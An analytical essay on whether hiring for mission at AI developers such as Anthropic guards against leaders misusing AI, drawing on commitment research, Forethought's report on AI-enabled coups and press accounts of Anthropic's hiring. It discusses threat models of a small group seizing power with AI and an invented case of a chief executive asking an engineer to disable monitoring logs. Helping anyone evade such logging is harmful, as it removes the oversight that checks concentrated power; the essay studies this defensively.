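# Hiring for mission and personal loyalty to leaders at AI developers

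## Mission, organization and leader: three things an employee can be loyal to

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Several of them say they have a purpose beyond profit, usually some version of making advanced AI go well for humanity, and prefer to hire people who believe in it. Anthropic, for instance, gives candidates a culture interview, a non-technical conversation about their values and their reasons for joining. This is called mission-aligned hiring, and charities, churches and political parties do it too. It matters more at a company whose product could give its leaders unusual power, because the staff may have to decide whether to help a leader abuse that power. Employees who believe in the mission might be the first to refuse, or the last if they have come to trust the leader as the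 mission's best guardian. Their belief may also matter much less than pay, job prospects and the law.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that human reluctance to follow illegal orders has long held rulers back. They rank the heads of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt such a seizure, and they expect this restraint to weaken as AI systems replace staff. As long as the work still needs people, a chief executive who wants to misuse AI needs some of them to cooperate and the others to keep quiet.

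People can do a lot to help a coup just by keeping quiet. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described a tactic from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. The plotters gather the senior officers, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence as support, and a minority can end up commanding an army that never backed it. The same tactic could work on employees who cannot tell where their colleagues stand. Staff loyalty can therefore be a safeguard or a weakness, depending on what staff are loyal to.

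### The object of loyalty

In *Foci and Bases of Commitment*, Becker (1992) distinguished the foci of commitment, the people and groups an employee feels attached to, from its bases, the motives for the attachment. He found that commitment to top management, the supervisor and the work group helped explain job satisfaction, the intention to quit and helpful behavior at work, beyond what commitment to the organization explained.

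Three kinds of commitment matter most at an AI developer. An employee can be committed to the mission, the purpose the company professes, which she could also pursue at another company or even against this one. She can be committed to the organization, including its survival, reputation and procedures, and her colleagues there. Or she can be committed to a leader, and might leave if that leader does. Personal loyalty, in the strict sense, is a commitment to a particular leader that would last even if the leader abandoned the mission or broke the rules. An engineer who admires her chief executive but would stop obeying him if he broke the rules is not personally loyal in this sense.

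Employees' commitment to a boss is partly distinct from their commitment to the firm. In *Foci And Bases Of Employee Commitment*, Becker, Billings and colleagues (1996) found that commitment to supervisors was more strongly associated with better job performance than commitment to the organization was. Chen, Tsui and Farh (2002), in *Loyalty to supervisor vs. organizational commitment*, found the same in China, both for job duties and for work beyond them. Performance appraisals may partly explain this, since supervisors have a dominant influence on them, as Cheng, Jiang and Riley (2003) noted in *Organizational commitment, supervisory commitment, and employee outcomes in the Chinese context*. They therefore expected commitment to the supervisor to matter for performance, but commitment to the organization to matter more for job satisfaction and the wish to leave.

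All this research concerns the immediate boss, who in most firms ranks well below the chief executive, and performing well is different from refusing an order. But the finding that a tie to a person and a tie to an institution are separate, with separate effects, still applies.

### Why people go along

Why an employee is committed matters as much as what she is committed to. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three ways people accept influence. In compliance, a person does what someone else wants in order to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, she does it because she values her tie to the person or group asking, and that tie is part of how she sees herself. In internalization, she does it because it fits her own values.

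*Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) tested the distinction on Black college freshmen, who each heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as powerful, with control over things the students needed, one as attractive, someone whose company they would want to keep, and one as credible, both expert and trustworthy. A fourth, for comparison, came across as none of these. The students then answered three attitude questionnaires. The speaker could see their answers to one, was only on their minds during another, and was neither watching nor on their minds during the third. The powerful speaker's influence depended on his being able to see the answers, and the attractive speaker's depended on the students having him in mind. The credible speaker's influence depended on neither.

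Kelman later extended the scheme from messages to societies and organizations. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), he recalled that he and Lee Hamilton had concluded that identification is the form of social control that suits authorities best. People who identify need less watching than people who merely comply. They also question less than people who have internalized the values, who judge each demand for themselves and give only conditional support. A survey the two ran in Boston in 1976, as part of research on American reactions to the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, fitted this conclusion. Respondents who related to the state through its values were readier to disobey illegitimate orders. Those who related to it through its rules, or through their role as citizens, leaned toward obedience and tended to deny personal responsibility for acts under orders. The respondents were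 answering a survey, not facing an order, so their answers are evidence about attitudes and only indirectly about conduct.

Someone may be committed to a mission by identification, meaning that she most values being one of the people who are making AI safe. If the group's leader redefines what such people do, she may well go along. Someone else may follow a leader by internalization, because he acts on values that she shares, and her support will end when he stops doing so. The second person is the better safeguard, even though her commitment is nominally to a leader rather than the mission. An employer would therefore want to know why a candidate believes in the mission, as well as whether she does.

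### When leader and mission part

A single question brings out the difference: what would this person do if the leader and the mission parted?

Ruth, an invented engineer, maintains the log that records every use of her company's strongest model. The company's stated purpose is that AI should benefit everyone, and the log exists so that nobody can use the model in secret. A committee of the board reads it. One evening the chief executive asks Ruth to switch off the log for his own account. He mentions a confidential merger and says he would like the request to stay between them. Forethought foresees that chief executives could make this type of request, demanding access without monitoring and giving productivity or legal liability as the reason.

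If Ruth's loyalty is to the leader, she switches the log off. That he asked is reason enough, and she tells no one.

If her loyalty is to the organization, she wants to know whether the company has approved turning off the log. She looks for the procedure and perhaps writes to the general counsel. She leaves the log on unless the right office signs an approval, even though turning it off harms its purpose just as much with approval as without. She may also keep the matter internal, since a scandal would hurt the company.

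If her loyalty is to the mission, and she has internalized it, she asks what the log is for, which a signature does not settle. She refuses, or insists that the committee agree first, and if the company overrules her she may resign or go to a regulator. But she has a weakness too: she decides by her values, so an argument that appeals to them can sway her. A clever chief executive would stop citing the merger and tell her instead that the log might leak to a less careful rival.

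Ruth could also have little or no loyalty and merely comply. She would then do as he says while he can check, and her answer would depend mostly on what she would lose by refusing and on her outside option, the best position she could have elsewhere.

Organizational researchers have recognized this kind of conflict but have observed few people in it. Cheng and colleagues wrote that when a supervisor's goals and the organization's goals conflict, subordinates have to "take sides", and that in Chinese firms, where personal relationships heavily influence decisions, they will tend to side with the supervisor. They based this claim on an unpublished dissertation. Their own survey of 538 subordinates and their supervisors at Taiwanese companies covered satisfaction, performance and the wish to leave, but did not test which side subordinates would take.

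### Why the loyalties look alike

On most days the chief executive asks Ruth to keep the log complete and to repair any gaps. She would do so promptly whether she were loyal to the chief executive, the company or the mission. When serving any of the three requires the same good conduct, a manager can't tell from watching her which loyalty she has.

Survey data suggest that this overlap is normal. In *Dual Commitment to Organization and Supervisor*, Meyer, Morin and Vandenberghe (2015) surveyed two samples of graduates of two Belgian institutions (481 and 264 people), most of them about 30 years old and working in many industries. They measured respondents' emotional attachment, sense of obligation and how much they thought they would lose by leaving, once for the organization and once for the supervisor, and then sorted them into five profiles. In three of the profiles, which covered 83 percent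 of the first sample and 80 percent of the second, people had similar commitment to both, whether weak, moderate or strong. A small group, 3 percent of the first sample and 13 percent of the second, felt a strong tie to their supervisor but stayed with the organization largely because they lacked alternatives.

The overlap is probably greater for senior leaders. Meyer and colleagues also describe a 1993 study by Becker and Billings, who sorted employees by their commitment to the organization, top management, supervisor and work group. Some employees were committed to all four, some to none, some mainly to the supervisor and work group, and some mainly to the organization and top management. No group was committed to the organization but not to top management, or the reverse. *From Perceived Supervisor Social Power to Employee Commitment* (Chénard-Poirier, Vandenberghe and Morin, 2021) found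 in samples from France, Canada and Romania that emotional commitment to a supervisor and to the organization were more closely linked when employees saw the supervisor as influential in the organization. The chief executive has the most influence in a company, so if the pattern extends that far, staff will find it hardest to separate loyalty to the company from loyalty to its chief executive, which is where the distinction matters most.

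Howard Klein and colleagues designed a four-item questionnaire that can measure commitment to anything, and Ohio State University makes it freely available. Its items, such as "How dedicated are you to", are followed by a blank, and the answers range from "not at all" to "extremely". An employer could fill the blank with the mission, the company and the chief executive in turn. Large differences between the scores would be informative. But if a new hire answered "extremely" to all three, the employer would still not know which she would give up first, and she may well not know herself.

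### Choosing people for loyalty

Rulers have the same difficulty with their officers, and many deal with it by appointing men they expect to be loyal, such as relatives, people from their own region or sect, and people who owe them a career. Political scientists call this coup-proofing, a term that also covers measures such as setting up rival forces to watch one another. Davidson described a civilian counterpart on AXRP, the head of state who fills courts and legislatures with loyalists. A ruler who selects for loyalty must pass over some abler candidates. He also has a reason to distrust gifted officers, who could organize a coup and would find a place under the next ruler. The resulting army is safer for him but worse at fighting. Loyalty to something above the ruler makes him less safe. Davidson thinks an American president would get little help from soldiers in a coup, because they are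 loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal to it too.

### Misuse and ordinary disagreement

Leadership misuse means that leaders use the company's AI or their own authority to gain or keep power illegitimately, or against the company's stated purpose. A policy disagreement, by contrast, concerns decisions that leaders have the right to make, even if they make them badly, such as when to release a model, which customers to accept, or how much to spend on safety research. Kelman treats authority as a right to make demands within specified domains, which subordinates have a duty to meet. They have no such duty when a demand falls outside those domains.

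Suppose that Ruth's board, after open discussion, decides to keep everyone's logs for a shorter time to protect employees' privacy. Ruth may find this reckless and argue against it, but the decision is still a policy that the board can reverse and outsiders can criticize. The chief executive's private request is different because it exempts only him, removes others' means of checking him, and comes with a plea for secrecy. These are reasonable warning signs but not proof, since some mergers really are confidential.

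The reference to a stated purpose makes the boundary harder to hold. Missions are broad, so an employee who thinks a military contract betrays the mission will call it misuse, while the executive who signed it will call it policy. The best available rule is probably to reserve "misuse" for cases where leaders evade those who could stop them or where the conflict with the stated purpose is plain, and to treat other decisions made openly as policy, even when many staff object. The distinction also limits what one can infer from dissent. Employees who publicly oppose a contract have shown that they will speak up when they disagree, but not that they would refuse a quiet request from a leader they trust. Likewise, an engineer who says nothing about contracts might still refuse to switch off the log.

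## The case that hiring for mission protects against misuse by leaders

An employee who joined a company for its purpose can judge its leaders against that purpose. Her compliance is also hard to buy, since money was not her main reason for joining. If the company hired her colleagues for their commitment to the same purpose, she can expect some of them to back her when she refuses an order. The officers in Singh's account gave in because each took the others' silence for consent. Employees who know that their colleagues share their purpose should be less likely to make that mistake.

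Executives who hire for mission mostly give other reasons for it, such as trust and unity, which is unsurprising because the safeguard would be against themselves. But they have made most of the claims that the argument depends on.

### A standard for judging leaders

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists putting the mission first as one of seven principles. It calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and adds that "none of us are bystanders". Taken literally, this places the mission above the chief executive and entitles any employee to object that he has departed from it. Ruth, the engineer whose chief executive wants his use of the model kept off the log, could quote the page to him.

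OpenAI's 2018 charter would give her something more specific to quote. In it, OpenAI says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity and commits to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". A chief executive who sought secret access to the strongest model to gain power would plainly be breaking that promise. Google DeepMind's mission of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity and Anthropic's principle of acting for the global good are both broad, and a capable executive could defend almost any decision under either.

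Leaders can also withdraw a specific promise. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. It dropped a pledge to stop training past a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that the company blamed competitive pressure and a lack of regulation. Critics implied that it was moving away from its founding identity. Anthropic made the change openly, so it counts as policy rather than misuse. Still, employees who had judged the leadership by the pledge had to decide whether to keep doing so after the company dropped it.

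### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic's selection for mission is the best documented. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an August 2026 report based on people familiar with the process, every candidate has a culture interview with an employee the company has nominated to conduct it. The interviewer asks how the candidate handled a moral quandary. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result.

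A former employee told Axios that Anthropic's interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. This may be why some applicants remember being asked about a stock crash and others remember only a general question about safety measures that would reduce revenue. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The company does not negotiate pay with candidates.

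Accounts differ on when the stock question began. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind indicate that candidates were already getting it in 2025. The interview itself is older. In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, said the company had held one "since day one". Interviewers most likely added the question in 2025 or not long before. If so, the longest-serving employees, who probably include many of those with the most authority, never had to answer it. But they joined when the stock was worth far less, which may be better evidence of their motives than an answer would have been.

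In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, recorded in January 2026 for the investment firm's podcast, Amodei named three of the qualities that Anthropic's hiring interview looks for. One is mission alignment, meaning that people are there because they care about the public benefit. Another is integrity, which she explained as having made "difficult decisions in their life to stand up for their values", whatever those values are. The third is collaboration. She had earlier told Bain Capital Ventures that companies should write their values down and assess them as objectively as possible, because interviewers otherwise go by "vibes" and hire people who resemble them. That advice also works against hiring for personal loyalty, since a manager who must score candidates on stated criteria has less room to pick his own admirers.

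Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, speaks more about trust. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said Anthropic had done an extraordinarily good job of holding together, and that people there trust their colleagues to be "working for the right reason". He contrasted this with unnamed AI companies where, he said, people fight and backstab each other. He also said he can speak to employees without a filter because "we try to hire people that we trust".

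This shared faith could greatly help an employee who refuses. If Ruth believes her colleagues came for the mission, she will expect them to take her side once they learn about the log. But Amodei was describing leaders' trust in their staff, and a safeguard against leaders depends on how readily staff will stop trusting them. An employee who trusts everyone's motives will probably trust the chief executive's too, and may accept his story about a merger. Anthropic encourages this trust on its careers page, where it asks staff to communicate directly while "assuming good intentions even in disagreement".

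Daniela Amodei's remarks on office politics can also be read both ways. She told Sixth Street that Anthropic's leaders openly tell one another when they think a decision is wrong, and that the company does not tolerate people who avoid a hard conversation and go behind a colleague's back instead. That norm makes it easier to object to ordinary decisions. It could also discourage Ruth from quietly asking a colleague about similar requests before she confronts the chief executive, and staff would need such conversations to learn that others had received them.

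### Harder to buy

In 2025, Meta was offering some AI researchers pay packages reported at up to $100 million. Amodei said many Anthropic employees refused, even though he did not match the offers. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million payout*, added that Anthropic kept more of its staff than Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. According to Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026), Amodei claimed in November 2026 that two people who had left came back within two weeks, apologizing.

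The refusals suggest that these employees wanted something other than the largest immediate offer, though not necessarily the mission. Some may have stayed for their equity, and that may have been the better financial choice, since Anthropic went public about 15 months later and ended its first day of trading with a market value of about $1.76 trillion. They may also have liked their colleagues or doubted Meta's prospects. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) found that leading researchers also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach.

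To put pressure on other companies, Dario Amodei has asked new hires to tell the rivals they rejected why they did so. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) quotes his reasoning: "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it". Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street that competitors had already set up teams for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, after candidates said such teams would make them more interested in joining. If she is right, people who care about a mission can change how companies behave before joining one. They have this influence because several companies want to hire them, and her example concerns research priorities, which a leader can change without giving up any power.

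*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), by Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, formalizes the idea that purpose can replace money. It models organizations such as schools, public agencies and nonprofits, where workers may care about the work itself. A worker chooses how much effort, e, to put into a project. The project succeeds with probability e, and the effort gives her a disutility of e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, on top of any pay. The better the organization's mission fits her values, the larger θ is. The employer cannot tie pay to effort, so he offers a bonus, b, if the project succeeds.

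Since she gains b + θ from success, her best choice is e = b + θ. The employer's expected gain from the bonus scheme is therefore (π − b)(b + θ), which is largest when b = (π − θ)/2. This holds if θ is smaller than π and the employer doesn't have to pay her more to match her outside option.

Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.4, and the project succeeds 40 percent of the time. A worker who also values success at 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.3, yet her project succeeds half the time. Matching people to a mission therefore gets more work for a smaller bonus. Besley and Ghatak also saw a drawback, because matched workers can entrench conservatism and resist innovation. If a new head turns the organization to a purpose she does not care about, she no longer values success, and he has to pay the larger bonus for less effort. This is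 bad for a school that needs reform, but useful when the new purpose is the leader's own power.

*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August 2026. These salaries are consistent with the model, because Anthropic's recruits have excellent outside options and an employer must then pay more however much they love the mission. But high pay makes motives harder to judge. A charity that pays badly learns something about a candidate's motives from their willingness to take the job. A company that may make its staff rich learns almost nothing from an acceptance, so it has to ask about motives instead. The stock question is a less reliable test than a low wage, because candidates give up nothing by answering well, and some pay for coaching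 beforehand.

Hiring for mission gives fairly limited protection against bribery. If a leader wants Ruth to do something that she believes would wreck the mission, he has to compensate her for that loss as well as for the risk, so she would require a larger bribe than a mercenary would. A rich leader might still be able to afford it. Fore put Amodei's fortune at $15.5 billion, and any leader with that much money could pay a handful of people more than they would otherwise earn in a lifetime.

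More importantly, her price depends on what she believes she is helping with. If the chief executive persuades her that the secret access serves the mission, θ lowers her price, and she may help him for nothing. The model does not rule this out, because it includes no improper orders and the mission its workers share is their employer's. It predicts that matched staff will work hard for less pay while they agree with the person in charge, but it does not predict how they would respond if he deceived them.

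People who don't care about personal wealth can still care about the share price. Anthropic matches employees' donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant, and its seven co-founders have committed to giving away 80 percent of their wealth. Someone who plans to give her shares away has little use for a bribe she would spend on herself. But she may still badly want the shares to keep their value because the causes she supports depend on it, and a leader could appeal to that concern.

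### What the interview questions test

The question about the stock is a good test of whether a candidate would accept a loss for the mission. But in the scenario the company's leaders have already made the right decision, and the employee only has to go along with it. Someone who would follow Dario Amodei anywhere can answer it as well as someone devoted to safety. To tell the two apart, an interviewer would have to reverse the scenario and ask what the candidate would do if the chief executive wanted to continue despite evidence for stopping, because stopping would send the stock to zero, and asked them to keep that evidence from the board.

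Axios compared the stock question with two public decisions by Anthropic. The company refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model at hacking, for safety reasons. These decisions are evidence of what Anthropic's leaders will do, though Axios noted that it is unclear whether they cost the company revenue overall. They provide little evidence about staff, who would have complied whether they were loyal to the mission or to the Amodeis.

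Other interview questions are more relevant. Exponent, an interview-preparation company, compiled its *Anthropic Culture Guide* from candidates' accounts. The guide includes questions about whether candidates would do work that conflicted with their morals and why, whether they have gone out of their way to uphold a principle, and whether they have concerns about Anthropic's approach or direction. Interviewers may follow up on a single answer for several minutes.

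The question about conflicting work is closest to Ruth's situation because it concerns refusing an assignment. But a candidate can answer it by imagining a task she finds distasteful, such as work on a weapon, without picturing a leader she admires asking for something improper. Past conduct is probably more informative. If she once refused a manager, an interviewer can ask what consequences she faced, whom she told, and whether she knew at the time that others agreed. The moral quandary question that Axios described could bring out such a story, but a candidate can choose a dilemma that doesn't involve a superior.

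Inviting candidates to criticize Anthropic is useful because it signals that criticism is acceptable. But a well-prepared candidate will have a respectable worry ready that everyone there has heard before, such as that the company is contributing to an AI race. Criticizing a strategy to a stranger also takes much less courage than contradicting one's own chief executive.

Some interview questions may even select against candidates who would oppose a leader. Exponent's list includes one about a time the candidate disagreed and later realized that the other person was right, and another about how she handled negative feedback. These questions are sensible, since people who never change their minds are hard to work with, but they reward giving way. A fair test of independence would also include a question about a time she held out and was right to. Exponent advises candidates not to be overly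 critical of past employers. Anyone who follows that advice will tone down her account of standing up to a bad boss, which an interviewer concerned about misuse most needs to hear.

The culture interview is also only one of several filters. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said the company looks for generalists, people with low ego, and empiricists who drop an idea when the data go against it (Burleigh, 2026, *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*). None of these traits concerns the mission. An empiricist might well ask the chief executive for evidence that the merger exists. The effect of low ego is harder to judge, because a modest person may be quick to assume that the boss knows better.

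### Growth and dilution

The protection also depends on how many employees are committed to the mission, and Anthropic has been growing very fast. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Amodei gave the headcount as 2,500 in February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at 3,500 in October, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put it at more than 5,000 in late November. That would mean some 1,500 hires in six weeks, so the October figure was probably out of date. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), which is about what you would expect if the staff had doubled since the start of the year.

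Amodei seems to share the worry. In early August, a source told Axios that Amodei was concerned that new talent was coming for the money rather than the mission. Six months earlier, he had praised everyone's faith in one another's motives. Critics replied that his company pays the most, as The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reported. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic remains true to its vision of AI systems that put safety and humans at the center.

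How much dilution matters depends on how a leader finds his helpers. Suppose he needs five people, picks them at random from the staff, and each decides independently whether to help. If half the staff would refuse, the chance that all five agree is about 3 percent. If only a fifth would refuse, it is about 33 percent. So when a leader cannot choose whom to ask, hiring for mission gives real protection, but dilution quickly reduces it.

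A chief executive can usually choose which employees he relies on. If nine in ten people at a company of 5,000 would refuse him, 500 would not, and he needs to find only five of them and put them in the right jobs.

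## The case that belief in a mission becomes loyalty to its leader

The calculation about the five helpers depends on the other employees recognizing misuse if they saw it. Critics of mission-aligned hiring doubt that they would. They think belief in a mission can turn into belief in whoever explains it, over some years and without anyone intending it.

A mission such as "safe AI for humanity" is too vague to settle whether to release a model, accept money from a Gulf state or stop training. Someone has to say what the mission requires, and at a young company that is usually the founder. The company then hires people who find the founder's answers convincing. Most people who are unconvinced don't apply, fail the interview or leave after a year or two. Those who remain hear the founder's reading of the mission from everyone around them and stop thinking of it as one reading among several.

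In this story, the founder's employees never swear loyalty to him and could sincerely deny feeling any. But it no longer helps to ask what they would do if the leader and the mission conflicted, because they would not see the conflict. Suppose Ruth's chief executive has told staff for years that the mission depends on staying ahead of a reckless competitor. When he asks her to switch off the log to protect that lead, he is appealing to something she already believes.

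### Who says what the mission requires

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate: tradition, law and charisma. Under legal authority, people obey whoever holds an office, within the limits set by rules. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they regard him as extraordinary. No rules bind him, so he can announce new duties and cancel old ones. Weber also thought this authority was fragile, because the leader has to keep proving himself and followers leave if he fails them. As the group grows and its members want salaries and careers, personal authority tends to turn into offices and rules, a process Weber called routinization.

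Some accounts of Dario Amodei fit the charismatic type. In August 2026 The Information published *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a profile by Cory Weinberg, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati. A major investor told them that Amodei is "more of a religious leader than he is a CEO". He leads through long essays and Slack messages and decides important strategic questions, but leaves pay, reorganizations and most of the organization chart to others, chiefly his sister Daniela. Twice a month he holds a companywide meeting that employees call "Dario's Vision Quests", where he opens a sprawling document and gives his views on AI, politics, warfare and society. Former employees said that the sense of historic purpose he gives the work strengthens loyalty.

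Amodei describes his job similarly, though more modestly. He told Fortune (2026) that the company had grown too large for him to weigh in on every technical and product decision, and that he had tried instead to keep its mission and values clear and everyone working toward that mission.

An investor's account is weak evidence of how an engineer would respond to an improper order. Frequent speeches also give staff a record to hold the speaker to, which a secretive executive would avoid creating. Anthropic also has legal authority in Weber's sense, since a trust appoints most of its board, and the board could reject Amodei's interpretation of the mission. It is unclear how much the board would rely on him for that interpretation. Weinberg and colleagues interviewed people close to Anthropic, and few of them could name a notable influence on Amodei other than his co-founders and his wife.

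### How agreement builds up

The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that three processes make an organization's members alike. People are drawn to organizations whose goals resemble their own (attraction), organizations pick applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people leave if they turn out not to fit (attrition). Because an organization's first goals come from its founder, the staff come to resemble the founder. Schneider thought this could endanger the organization, since people who think alike may be slow to notice that circumstances have changed.

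Schneider and three colleagues later compared personality tests from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations, and found that managers at the same organization tended to have similar personalities. Personality differs from opinions about AI, but an employer that asks candidates about their values can presumably select for those values more strictly than most firms select for personality.

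The filters don't need to be strict, because they compound. Suppose 60 percent of a company's applicants share the founder's reading of the mission, and the interview passes 90 percent of them and 30 percent of the others. About 82 percent of the people hired will then share it. If 10 percent of those who agree and 30 percent of those who disagree leave each year, about 88 percent of the hires who remain after two years will share it, even though no single rejection or resignation would look odd to a manager.

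Anthropic appears to select employees more strictly than its competitors do. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, also for The Information, Palazzolo wrote that some researchers call its workforce "cultish", and that the company's behavioral interview counts for more than at most firms and focuses more on ethics. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants get through it unscathed. The engineer also said that recruiters ask many candidates' former colleagues and friends about the candidates' character.

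All this could select for devotion to the mission as easily as for devotion to its leader. The critics need evidence that Anthropic selects for Amodei's version of the mission, and the Washington Post's November 2026 account of the company's culture comes closest to providing it. According to *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), a summary in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao, the Post likened the hiring process to an interrogation of believers and reported that Amodei's ideas are an important consideration in interviews. The Post also described tight bonds of loyalty among staff who have both high pay and the prospect of saving humanity.

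The effect depends largely on how interviewers use those ideas. Asking a candidate whether she has read the chief executive's essays tests whether she prepared. Asking where she thinks the essays are wrong, and hiring her if she answers well, would select for independence. Interviewers would produce the uniformity that Schneider described only if they marked her down for disagreeing.

Opposition to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, strongly united Anthropic's founders when they left OpenAI to start the company, according to someone who talked to them often at the time. This person told Weinberg and colleagues that the opposition became "an incredibly productive rallying cry". A company that recruits people who share this fear of a rival leader is especially exposed to the argument in Ruth's case, that breaking the rules would keep power from someone worse. The fear may be well founded,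 which would make the argument harder to resist.

### Control without orders

In *Culture as Social Control* (1996), Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman explained how shared values come to govern what people do. Formal control, such as supervision and targets, works only where managers can check. But when people care about their colleagues' opinion and agree on what is proper, they keep one another in line all day, and may feel freer than they would under rules even though they conform more. O'Reilly and Chatman found that companies with strong cultures use techniques similar to those of religious sects and cults. These groups get members to make voluntary sacrifices, which the members then justify to themselves. Leaders make symbolic gestures, colleagues send consistent signals, and approval is a large part of the reward.

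Ivan Vendrov's *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) has examples of most of these. It covers October 2022 to May 2023, when he had a junior role at the company, which had about forty people when he arrived. A recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov could not quite tell whether the job offer depended on it, and he said yes. After the company surprised staff with a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder posted on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. At lunch, someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things, and after an awkward pause the conversation moved on.

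How Vendrov handled his doubts is more relevant to the critics' case than these scenes, which you could find at many earnest nonprofits. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would put its models to beneficial use, but others had already made most of the decisions. He also could not see how its approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, would work for more powerful models. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leadership was, in his words, "very responsive to criticism", so he suppressed his doubts. By December he still felt that the company was not doing what mattered. "I can't win any of the arguments", he wrote, and he concluded that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence.

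He deferred because the other side argued better. Nobody silenced him, and he never mentions being afraid to speak. As with Kelman's credible speaker, this kind of influence lasts when nobody is watching. This makes internalized values a good safeguard when a leader goes wrong, but it also means that a leader who persuades his staff of something false doesn't have to supervise them to keep them acting on it. If Ruth treats losing an argument as a reason to comply, a clever chief executive can get her to comply by arguing better than she does. She would be a better safeguard if she refused some requests, such as secret access to the model, even when she could not answer the case for them.

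Vendrov cautioned that he worked from memory, gave the gist of conversations, and changed identifying details. He said the piece does not describe "what Anthropic is like" and that emotionally intense moments are overrepresented because he remembers them best. His doubts concerned research strategy, where a junior employee is often right to defer to more experienced colleagues.

### How Anthropic revised its pledge

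Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest public example of leaders revising what the mission requires. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge dated from the policy's first version and covered both developing and deploying models.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons beyond competition and the lack of regulation. It had found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but slower, more careful studies have not shown that the risk is high either. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels, citing a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently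 not possible". In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding and will publicly grade itself on. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts will review in certain circumstances. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that a halt to Anthropic's own training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

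The fullest defense comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and married Daniela Amodei in 2017. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and was enthusiastic about nearly all of it. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. He said a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and that Anthropic's had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepted that many people had understood the policy as a promise to stop, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

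Some of the people who joined between 2023 and 2026 presumably had that impression too. Their reading of the policy differed from the leadership's, and the leadership's prevailed. That is the first step of the mechanism critics describe, and it happened even if Anthropic's reasons were all sound. Karnofsky's reasons are serious, since a rigid commitment can oblige a company to keep measures that no longer reduce risk.

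It is harder to tell whether the later steps followed. Karnofsky thought a common attitude to the new policy was reluctant agreement that the changes were necessary. Staff could have reacted that way either because they deferred to their leaders or because they weighed the reasons and found them good enough.

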